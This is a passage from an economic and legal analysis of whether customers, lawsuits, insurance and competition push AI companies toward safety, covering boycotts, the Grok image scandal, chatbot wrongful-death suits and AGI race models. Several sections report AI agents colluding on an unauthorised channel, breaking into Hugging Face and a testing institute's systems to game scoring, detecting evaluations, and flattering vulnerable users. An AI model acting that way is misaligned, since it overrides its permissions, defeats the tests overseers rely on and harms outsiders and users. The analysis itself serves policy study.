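| Grok | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% |

ChatGPT's share fell 9.8 percentage points between January and April, but it had already fallen 8.6 points in the previous three months. The boycott is easier to see in which rivals gained share. Before January, Gemini gained almost all of what ChatGPT lost, but between January and April, Claude gained more than Gemini. Claude's visits more than doubled from February to March. ChatGPT's visits stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion a month throughout, so it lost share mainly because its rivals grew.

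The protest may not explain most of Claude's growth either. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a March briefing from another analytics firm, notes that Claude had been climbing the app rankings since late January, and credits better products and advertising more than the Pentagon dispute. The share of Claude's app users who stopped using it had fallen from 55% in August to 36% in February, and Anthropic also ran its Super Bowl advertisements in February. But Apptopia doesn't separate these causes statistically, and the jump in downloads matches the dispute almost to the day. Perhaps the protest led people to try Claude sooner, and they stayed because they liked it.

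Many Claude users kept ChatGPT as well. The June edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 65.8% of Claude's US app users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January. Claude's share of daily US chatbot app users rose from 1.3% in December to 16.6% in July, then slipped to 14.4% in August, according to a later Apptopia briefing, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026).

The published revenue figures are a poor measure of the boycott. Anthropic earned more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, but mostly from businesses. Claude's in-app subscription revenue in the US rose by 28% and then 25% on the two days around the deal. This is a clearer sign that protesters spent money, though the increase was small for a company of Anthropic's size. OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese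 report that cites Bloomberg. That number may include business users left out of the February figure of 50 million. OpenAI's advertising revenue run rate also grew from just over $100 million in spring to $1 billion later in the year.

Anthropic's refusal cost it less than it might have feared. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the Pentagon's formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, affected only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. The $200 million at stake was little more than 1% of what the company earned in the first half of 2026. A smaller company with one large government customer could not have refused so easily.

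### What keeps people from leaving

QuitGPT asked unusually little of users, because Claude and Gemini could do most of what ChatGPT did and both had free versions. But users still lost something by moving to a rival, which economists call a switching cost. Someone who has spent two years telling ChatGPT about their work must explain it all again or accept worse answers for a while.

Rivals can make switching easier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Anthropic had recently released a feature that let people import another assistant's memory of them into Claude, and that volunteers posted guides to deleting a ChatGPT account and moving. ChatGPT also had an export function, and most people in Zou's survey had already tried a second assistant. Even so, Apptopia estimated that only about 25% of ChatGPT's app users stopped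 using it in February, the lowest rate among the apps Apptopia follows.

A protest against Google or Microsoft would be harder to organise. Google builds Gemini into Android phones and its search engine, so a person who deletes the app may still use Gemini every day. Microsoft's consumer Copilot app lost 84% of its daily US users between March and July 2026, but Momentic says most Copilot use happens inside Windows, the Edge browser and Microsoft's office software. Businesses supplied more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue that spring, and home users cannot directly withdraw that money.

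The users who care most may also be the first to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman made this point in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which distinguishes customers who leave from those who stay and complain. If the users who worry most about surveillance move to Claude, OpenAI will have fewer customers who would object to its next contract.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The break-in is a more direct test than the Pentagon contract of whether users punish unsafe AI, because OpenAI failed to control the technology itself. No comparable exodus appears in the figures. ChatGPT's web visits rose 11% between July and October, and 26% in the United States. Its weekly users rose from nearly 1 billion to 1.2 billion in about two months.

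Daily use of chatbot apps in the US fell that summer, but it fell across most of the market and had been falling since May, before the attack. The drop might reflect summer holidays, growing dislike of AI or something else.

ChatGPT's growth doesn't prove that the attack didn't hurt OpenAI, because ChatGPT might have grown faster without it. One way to estimate the missing growth is to compare ChatGPT with its rivals over the same months, but the estimate depends on which rival is chosen. ChatGPT did much better than Gemini, whose visits fell by 2%, but much worse than Claude, whose visits rose by 29%. New models, prices and advertising also affected all three. For instance, OpenAI's Astra model impressed many customers during that period, which could have hidden a loss of trust.

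Users also had less reason to act than in February. The victim was another company, and most people who used ChatGPT for homework or recipes noticed no change. To leave in protest, they would have had to understand what an AI agent had done in a test, decide OpenAI was at fault, and find a rival they believed was safer.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

In early January 2026, people on the social network X were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real women into sexualised images, and some of the pictures showed children. Most of the victims were third parties who hadn't asked Grok for anything, while the customers who typed the requests usually got what they wanted.

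Grok's users did not leave in large numbers while the scandal over its images was in the news. Fortune (2026) reported that Grok's share of the chatbot app market had reached a record 15.2%, up from 1.6% a year before. Apptopia found that its US share of daily users kept rising through February, and that the average daily user was spending nearly 22 minutes in the app, up from under 14 the previous August. But new downloads fell every month from February to July, which could mean some people stayed away. Blacker (2026) reports that Grok's daily US users fell by 28.2% between April and June, mostly because casual users left, but does not connect this to the scandal. By then the scandal was months old, and more of Grok's remaining users were also trying Claude and ChatGPT.

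Governments acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and the European Commission did so on 26 January. X had at first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which critics said only made abuse a paid feature. On 14 January it announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

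The timing suggests that X responded more to regulators than to customers, although public anger helped prompt the regulators to act. A regulator could fine X or block it in a whole country, while a woman in one of the photographs might never have had a subscription to cancel.

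## Which harms escape the customer, and do lawsuits make companies pay for them?

Customers put little pressure on companies to prevent harm to outsiders, harm that takes years to appear, rare disasters, or accidents that happen before a product goes on sale. Liability is the obvious remedy, because people who aren't customers may still be able to sue. In the rule for the company's decision, expected damages (L) can be large even when buyers bear none of the harm, although courts also have trouble with some of these kinds of harm.

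### What customers miss

Cybercrime can harm outsiders far more than it earns the AI company whose product is used. *Who Pays?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists some ransoms that hackers have collected, including $4.4 million from the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and $19 million from a law firm in 2026. These attacks may not have involved AI, but if a criminal used a $200 monthly subscription to carry out a similar one, the AI company would earn $200 from an attack that cost the victim millions.

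Customers can't see slow harms in time to respond to them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, warns that AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Even for well-documented misuse, such as scams and fake intimate images, it found little systematic data on frequency or severity. It also covers risks to human autonomy. If years of relying on a chatbot made people worse at thinking for themselves, most would have renewed their subscriptions many times before they noticed, and none could know how well they would have thought without it.

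Economists call these cases market failures, because buyers and sellers leave society worse off by pursuing their own interests. Companies can still choose to deal with the harm. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such efforts remain voluntary.

Many victims of the largest disasters would be people who haven't been born yet. Krueger's argument that safety from catastrophe is a common good applies to everyone alive, and a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) extends it to future generations. Extinction would mean they never live, but they can't buy a safer product or sue the maker of a dangerous one. The lecture concludes that existing institutions will probably spend too little on preventing extinction.

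### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A week later, OpenAI worked out that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

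Hugging Face wasn't buying anything from these agents, and no customer could have refused to use them, because OpenAI was running a test and not providing a service. Even fully informed customers who cared a lot about safety could only have threatened to leave afterwards. Fear of that reaction could still have made OpenAI more careful, but ChatGPT kept growing after the attack. OpenAI did pause some of its training.

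Accidents like this may become more common as companies test more capable agents. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* describes a similar attempt at the UK's AI Security Institute, where a model tried to break into the institute's testing systems to find the answers to an impossible task. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often detect when they are being tested, which makes dangerous behaviour harder to discover before release.

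In some ways the Hugging Face attack is an easy case for a court, because the victim can afford lawyers and OpenAI has admitted that its agents were responsible. But damages would cover the cost of one break-in, which may not reflect the harm that 700 agents could have done to a hospital or a power grid.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, as *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack when they warn of agents that commit computer crimes. Their main charge, however, is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they weren't, which concerns what it told its customers and their parents. Iowa also brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

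### Why it matters whether a chatbot is a product

*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* explains that liability has an advantage over a ban because a company that must pay for the harm its product causes can still sell it if the benefits exceed the harm. Its example is a steam train whose sparks set fire to a farmer's crops. If the railway must pay for the fires, it will fit a device to catch the sparks whenever that costs less than the burnt crops. But if the farmer could prevent the fires more cheaply by planting clover, making the railway pay for everything would remove the farmer's reason to plant it.

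Software companies have mostly avoided paying damages for the harm their products cause. The AI policy writer Dean Ball calls this protection a "liability wall" in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Users accept long contracts in which the developer disclaims responsibility, and courts have found it hard to say what a careful programmer should have done. Makers of physical goods once used similar disclaimers, until judges stopped enforcing them.

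If a court treats a chatbot as a product, the user's lawyers can argue that its design was defective or that the company failed to warn of a danger. They still have to show that the defect caused the injury. Ball explains that American courts now tend to judge design defects by weighing the product's risks against its usefulness, so a company doesn't automatically pay when its product hurts someone.

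### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, claiming that its app's design had contributed to her son's death and that the company had failed to warn families of the danger. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed. She ruled that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

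This distinction could be hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a chatbot's habit of agreeing with a desperate person is both a result of its design and part of what it says.

Character.AI and Google settled the case before it reached a jury. Conway's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and no appeals court reviewed it. Because the settlement's terms are secret, other AI companies learned very little about how much a similar death might cost them, so the settlement deters them less than a published one would. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats before it settled, so a lawsuit may help to change a product before the case ends.

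### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that joined it

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, his father says Adam mentioned suicide about 250 to 270 times and ChatGPT mentioned it about 1,300 times. The parents say the chatbot knew he was suicidal and continued the conversations.

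OpenAI denies responsibility. Its response, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, blames the harm wholly or partly on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". This is like putting some of the responsibility on the farmer in the railway example. The defence is reasonable when the user could easily have prevented the harm, but much weaker when the user is a teenager in crisis and the company's software could have detected the danger in what he typed.

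The company says it has since trained ChatGPT to notice signs of distress, calm the conversation, withhold dangerous details and direct people to support. It also introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. The timing suggests that the lawsuit had some effect, but the publicity and questions from regulators that came with it may have contributed too.

The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated it with eleven others. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all twelve until a new trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. The plaintiffs who requested coordination argue that ChatGPT was defective because it flattered users, remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy and encouraged people to keep talking. Their lawyers also filed Garcia's suit, which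 they call the country's first wrongful-death case against an AI company.

Coordination saves everyone from arguing the same questions twelve times. It also raises the stakes for OpenAI, because an early ruling could affect all of the cases. But delay weakens the incentive to make products safer, because a company that discounts future costs by 15% a year treats damages due in five years as about half as large. In October 2026 lawyers were still filing cases they expected to join the proceeding, and Hindustan Times' survey of the lawsuits that month mentioned no verdict.

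In a recent case, a family alleges that ChatGPT helped their daughter stop taking her epilepsy medication without her doctors' knowledge. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the family's lawyers compare two parts of OpenAI's public rules for its models. Users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against giving regulated medical advice has less authority. OpenAI hasn't yet answered in court, and the difference may have an innocent explanation, such as that a strict rule on medical questions would also block many useful answers. If the lawyers are right, though, the comparison is evidence that liability influences what companies do. Publishers and film studios can afford to sue over every copied work, while patients usually can't sue over every bad answer, so a company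 that responds to lawsuits would protect copyright first.

### When the victim never used the chatbot

Some plaintiffs are suing over harm to people who had no dealings with OpenAI. In August 2025 a former technology worker in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself. Two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. The suit on behalf of his mother's estate is among the twelve coordinated cases in California. The other is in federal court, where OpenAI has failed to stop it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

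OpenAI has a stronger defence in cases like these, because American courts are often reluctant to make a company protect strangers from its customers' crimes. A widow in Florida is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts widely accept this argument, L will be close to zero for the same harm that customers ignore.

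A court can also step in before anyone is hurt. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a woman asked a San Francisco judge to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT because she feared he would use it to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. The judge kept it blocked and ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs. But she could ask for this only because she knew who was threatening her and which chatbot he used, two things the victim of an anonymous scam usually doesn't know.

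State lawsuits can cover some losses that individual lawsuits can't. Someone who loses $300 because of bad tax advice won't hire a lawyer, but an attorney general can sue on behalf of everyone in the state who received such advice. The October complaints include financial losses and harm to critical thinking as well as deaths. Florida sued on similar grounds in June, so judges in nine states may now answer many of the same questions differently.

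### The most a company can lose

Winning damages in court is worth little if the company can't pay them. Character.AI's bankruptcy is a small example, because any family that wins damages may have to share what remains of the company with its other creditors. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Once the likely damages exceed what such a company can pay, the risk of a larger award doesn't deter it from causing more harm, because it has nothing more to lose.

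A large enough disaster would make any AI company judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes. Ball gives the example of a criminal who uses one of Anthropic's models in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when the company is worth $800 billion. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) calculates from this example that even if Anthropic lost its entire value, at least $4.2 trillion, or 84% of the damage, would fall on other people. Baker thinks the true share is higher, because much of the company's value would disappear once it faced damages that large. He assumes that $400 billion in damages would be enough to ruin it, so its incentives would not reflect the remaining 92% of the loss.

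Ball concludes that the company has "little incentive" to prevent such a disaster. Baker objects that $400 billion is a lot to lose, and that the problem is how far the company's incentive falls short of society's. Suppose the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and every $20 million spent on prevention makes it ten times less likely, which is what Baker's figures imply.

| | What the company would lose | What society would lose |
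|---|---|---|
| Loss if the attack happens | $400 billion | $5 trillion |
| Expected loss with no prevention | $40 million | $500 million |
| Spending that pays for itself | $13.3 million | $35.2 million |
| Chance of the attack after that spending | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 575,000 |

The company would stop spending once another dollar saved it less than a dollar. By then it would have spent more than a third of the ideal amount, but the attack would still be about 12 times as likely as it should be.

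Managers may not even do this calculation. Ball writes in his essay on liability that evidence from other industries suggests managers tend to disregard extreme risks, because the losses are too large to think about usefully. Managers do have reasons to be careful that aren't in the table, such as protecting their own lives. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who writes on AI liability, grants this in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), but points out that the threat of its own destruction deters a company less than having to pay for eight billion deaths would. After the worst disasters, nobody would be alive to bring a lawsuit.

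The limit matters less for smaller disasters. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) mentions that Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, which a company worth $800 billion might be able to pay for. But the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, 20 times the company's value.

### Charging more for near misses

If nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, courts could charge more for smaller accidents that show a catastrophe was possible. In 2023 Robin Hanson proposed a formula for this:

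**D = (M + H) × F^N**

D is what the company pays and H is the harm the AI did. M is a minimum amount that applies even if the harm was slight. N is the number of warning signs, from a list of eight, that helped cause the accident. The list includes an AI that deceives people on purpose, improves itself or fights its owner for control, and an owner who fails to monitor it properly. Each sign counted in N multiplies the damages by F.

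If M were $1 million and F were 3 (both invented values), an accident that did $10 million of harm would cost the company $11 million if it involved none of the warning signs and $891 million if it involved four. The company would therefore have a strong reason to remove the warning signs before they contributed to something worse.

Weil would base the extra damages on the size of the risk the company took. In an example from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an AI system harms 100 people in a clinical trial and each loses $100,000, so ordinary damages would be $10 million. The court also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million. A company that expected to pay this much would have to treat the catastrophic risk as a cost of its own, even if the catastrophe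 never happened.

Both proposals work only if a small accident hurts somebody first, since Hanson's formula doesn't apply to an AI that tries to escape and harms no one. The sudden leap in capability that Askell and colleagues worry about might cause a large accident with no small one before it. A company might also learn to prevent small accidents, or hide them, without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger and would make the extra damages depend on how closely the risk of small accidents is linked to the risk of catastrophe, so that a company saves most by fixing faults that could also cause a disaster.

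Under Weil's version, courts would also have to estimate a risk that experts can't agree on. If a jury put the risk at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the extra damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. American courts might not allow either award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and these would be 200 and 20 times the ordinary damages. Hanson's formula is easier to apply because a court only has to count warning signs, but whoever chose the value of F would have to guess at the same unknown risk.

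### Making competitors share the bill

Friedman, a law student when he published his proposal, would make the other leading AI companies pay any damages that the company that caused the harm couldn't. He took the idea from the funds that American states use to protect policyholders when an insurance company fails. Suppose one company causes $1.5 trillion of damage and can pay only $800 billion. The others would owe the remaining $700 billion, and a company that accounted for 30% of their combined risk would pay $210 billion of it.

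Each company would then have a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. Friedman expects the companies to inspect one another, agree on safety standards and share tools that make AI easier to control. Today, a company that develops such a tool may gain little by giving it away, but under this scheme every accident the tool prevented at other companies would reduce what its developer might have to pay. Friedman suggests exempting these agreements from competition law.

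A company might take more risks if its competitors had to help pay for the damage. Friedman would prevent this by making the company pay as much as it can before competitors contribute anything. He also points out that victims already bear part of the losses companies cause. Competitors are better placed than victims to notice recklessness and stop it.

His method of dividing the bill is less convincing. He suggests estimating each company's risk from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. These are easy to measure but mostly reflect a company's size. Unless the formula also measured safety work, a careful company would owe as much as a reckless one of the same size, so it would save little by being careful. The scheme would also need courts willing to find AI companies liable, as Friedman acknowledges. And it would be hard to collect from foreign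 companies, or from people who modify a model that anyone can download.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could make companies safer before a disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how this works for boilers, buildings and cars. The insurer inspects them, requires precautions and charges more to insure riskier ones, so an owner who reduces the danger saves money straight away. A government could make AI companies buy such insurance, as most governments do with drivers.

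Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that existing insurance policies for cyberattacks and general business liability cover many risks from AI. Some insurers have started to exclude certain AI incidents because they fear very large claims, while others are selling new policies specifically for AI. The exclusions may be hard to enforce, because an insurer can't always prove that AI played a part in a cyberattack. If professional investigators can't prove this, an ordinary customer is unlikely to either.

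Insurers have good reason to be nervous about AI, because they can predict their costs when accidents are fairly rare and mostly independent, and AI failures may be neither. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance a year of an AI failure costing $1 million. If the failures are independent, about 100 happen each year, and the insurer pays between $70 million and $130 million in almost every year. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year in 100. The average cost is the same, but the second pattern could bankrupt the insurer. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026) raises a related worry about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that prompted warnings from cybersecurity experts. If AI makes serious attacks common, the assumptions behind cyber insurance no longer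 hold.

Insurers also lack records of past losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends collecting this data, licensing independent organisations to check AI systems, and preparing a federal scheme for losses that private insurers can't absorb. The model for the scheme is the Price-Anderson Act, which covers American nuclear power. Each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the plants contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, the companies owe nothing unless Congress decides otherwise. The law makes compensation more reliable, but it also caps what a disaster can cost the industry, and judgment-proof companies already face too little of the cost of any harm they do.

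Compulsory insurance would probably change small companies the most. A start-up with $5 million has only that much to lose, but if it had to carry $1 billion of cover, its insurer could lose far more and would have a reason to inspect it. A company worth $800 billion could already lose more than $10 billion, so a policy of that size wouldn't increase the amount at stake, though the inspections might still be useful.

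*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure the largest risks and charge AI companies in advance. If the 1 in 10,000 chance in Baker's example were annual, a fair fee would be $500 million a year. A company that made the attack ten times less likely would save $450 million a year, so it would have the right incentive even though it could never pay for the disaster itself. To set the fees, the government would ask experts to estimate the risk, including some who work for the companies. It would reward answers that are more common than the experts as a group predicted, which is meant to encourage honesty. But honest experts can still be wrong, and if they estimated the risk at a tenth of its true size, the fee would be a tenth of what it should be.

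### What heavy liability could cost

Liability can also make a company withdraw something useful. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. Suppose a chatbot's answers prevented 1,000 serious illnesses a year and caused 10, and each illness cost $1 million. Society would gain a net $990 million a year. But if the company earned only $5 million from health questions and had to pay $10 million for the illnesses it caused, it would stop answering those questions. Users can't easily tell which answers helped or harmed them, so they won't pay the company what the helpful ones are worth or punish it for the harmful ones.

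Ball fears this outcome. He notes that American law limited or waived liability for COVID-19 vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media, and he thinks software has driven innovation partly because developers were hard to sue. He would consider protecting AI companies from most lawsuits if they met agreed safety standards. He also suggests that they negotiate contracts with business customers that specify in advance who pays for which accidents. Contracts work for a hospital or a florist that buys an AI system, but the people the system might injure don't take part in the negotiations. Ball would have the contracts provide compensation for them, and he accepts that this approach probably wouldn't cover catastrophes.

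Lawsuits may also protect large companies from competition. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog published by Reason, points out that OpenAI can afford to hire the best lawyers and occasionally lose, while a new competitor might stay out of the market. It adds that the same is true of other products, and that the law doesn't try to encourage innovation by excusing the makers of driverless cars from paying for crashes.

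How much companies pay depends largely on which rule the courts use. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that building powerful systems that nobody understands is abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite, so a company should pay for the foreseeable harm even if it was careful. Tech Policy Press makes a similar case in response to OpenAI's accident. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan prefers ordinary negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, because this rule gives more weight to the benefits that risky activities bring to others. Under negligence, the company in the health example would pay for the 10 illnesses only if reasonable care would have prevented them, so it would be more likely to keep helping the other 1,000 people.

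Courts can apply different rules to different things an AI company does. Negligence seems better suited to medical answers, where the same feature helps many people and hurts a few. There is a much better case for the stricter rule in accidents like the one at Hugging Face. Making OpenAI pay whenever its test agents break into someone else's computers might make testing more expensive, but it wouldn't take a useful product away from anyone.

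## Does competition between AI companies raise or lower safety?

If a company spends an extra six months testing a model, a rival may release a similar one first and take its customers. But rivals also copy one another, so a company that adopts a good safeguard might force the others to adopt it too.

Competition can lead businesses that buy AI to spend more on safety, as in Tsoy's model, because safer AI can lower their costs, for example when a travel agency's chatbot makes fewer mistakes. It may not have the same effect on the companies that build the most advanced models, because being first might be worth an enormous amount to them, and the worst accidents would hurt all of them, whichever company was responsible.

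### A model of the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. They make four main assumptions:

1. Each firm has limited resources, which it divides between speed and safety.
2. Speed makes a firm more likely to build AGI first. Safety work makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.
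3. The first firm to build AGI gains something enormously valuable.
4. A catastrophe hurts every firm, including any that stayed out of the race.

Their central result is that dividing the same resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous, because each firm moves resources from safety to speed. A plausible reason is that a firm's own safety work matters most if it wins, and having more rivals makes winning less likely.

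Once there are enough rivals, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, meaning that on average they would be better off if nobody built it. They race anyway "because other firms are racing," Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A firm that stayed out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it might as well try to win.

The same turning point determines whether giving every firm more resources makes AGI safer. AGI always arrives sooner, but when there are few firms it is also safer, because they can do more safety work. In that case, limiting their computing power could make AGI less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can slow its rivals by committing to caution, if the rivals believe the commitment, and that a cautious government project could have a similar effect.

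Economists disagree about whether more competitors make AI companies more reckless. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of the same three economists, two competitors are enough to create the danger, but adding more makes companies less reckless. Choi and colleagues find that competition can make companies too slow to release AI, because each waits to learn from its rivals' mistakes. These results are all theoretical, so they are a poor guide to whether breaking up a large AI company would make its products safer.

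### Why two firms might race at a loss

An invented game shows how firms can end up in a race that they expect to lose money on. Two firms each choose to be careful or fast. The winner gets a prize worth 100, but only if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe costs each firm 600, so a firm's expected payoff is

**(1 − risk) × chance of winning × 100 − risk × 600**

If both are careful, for example, each expects 0.98 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.02 × 600, which is 49 − 12, or 37.

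| What the firms do | Chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50% each | 2% | 37 each |
| One fast, one careful | 80% for the fast firm, 20% for the careful one | 6% | 39.2 for the fast firm, −17.2 for the careful one |
| Both fast | 50% each | 10% | −15 each |
| One drops out | None for the firm that drops out | 5% | −30 for the firm that drops out |

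If its rival is careful, a firm gets 39.2 by going fast and 37 by being careful. If its rival goes fast, the firm gets −15 by going fast and −17.2 by being careful. Going fast is better by 2.2 in both cases, so both firms go fast and each expects to lose 15, even though both know that each would gain 37 if both were careful. Neither drops out, because a firm that did would expect to lose 30.

A firm that simply promised to be careful would not slow its rival here, because the rival would still do better by going fast. This result differs from that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, partly because these firms can only be fast or careful and can't slow down a little. A conditional promise could work, though. If one firm could convince the other that it would be careful for exactly as long as the other was, the other would get 37 by being careful and −15 by going fast.

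Going fast wins by only 2.2, and small changes to the game reverse the result:

| Change to the game | Advantage of going fast |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 |
| The prize is 200 | 28.4 |
| The prize is 90 | −0.4 |
| A fast firm beats a careful one 75% of the time, not 80% | −2.5 |
| A catastrophe costs each firm 700 | −1.8 |
| Customers pay a careful firm an extra 3, or a regulator fines a fast one 3 | −0.8 |

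Whether real companies face such a race depends on how much they gain by being slightly ahead. A critique in Lawfare disputes that they gain very much, arguing that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy new discoveries, and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep people on a social network where their friends are. If so, the benefit of being first is smaller than in the race models. Executives may still race if they believe the benefit is large.

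The last row of the table shows how customers, courts and regulators could help. A penalty only has to exceed what a firm gains by going fast, which can be far less than the full cost of a catastrophe. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) similarly concludes that the race will stop only if companies bear enough of the cost of ruin to make safety research necessary for profit. But the fine or the reward from customers has to grow with the prize. If the prize were 200, it would have to be more than 28.4.

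### Would parents take such a risk?

In the game, even AI developers with children could accept a serious chance of catastrophe, though some people think they never would. The loss of 600 can already include everything that developers fear for their families, and firms still go fast. No firm can choose a risk of zero. If its rival goes fast, a firm raises the risk from 6% to 10% by going fast too. If it drops out, its employees' children still face a 5% risk, and it has no chance of the prize.

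Parenthood could still change the outcome if it made the loss large enough. A developer who put the loss at 700 would be careful, and one who wanted only to minimise the risk to a child would drop out if the rival was fast. So loving parents might or might not take part in a dangerous race. Many might also believe that their own company would handle AGI more safely than its rivals, a reason to race that the game leaves out.

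An experiment with people gives some support to this. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe actions in a race, and each unsafe action added to their risk. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. Participants also responded to their opponent's actions and to falling behind, and those who started unsafely tended to continue. Running an AI company is very different from playing a laboratory game, but the results suggest that people can act unsafely in a race even if they don't enjoy taking risks.

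### When rivals can slow down together

The two firms in the invented game choose only once, but real companies can watch each other for years and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about their own profits would slow down without a government forcing them to.

In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed it. Each firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, the leader eventually pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up, since a disaster would end its profits too. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Firms are more likely to slow down if safety research advances quickly and if they care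 more about future profits.

Secrecy makes an informal truce between rival firms harder to keep. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain by breaking the truce. For the truce to hold, each firm has to be able to see what goes on inside the other's laboratories.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how much a common speed limit could reduce the risk of catastrophe when AI labs race. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human experts in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held them to the pace that was best for all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%.

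The slower path is much safer because safety research has time to build up. Gan assumes that each year of research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been, so four extra years would cut it to less than 2%. If a system were equally dangerous at every stage and training added no danger of its own, slowing down would only expose people to it for longer.

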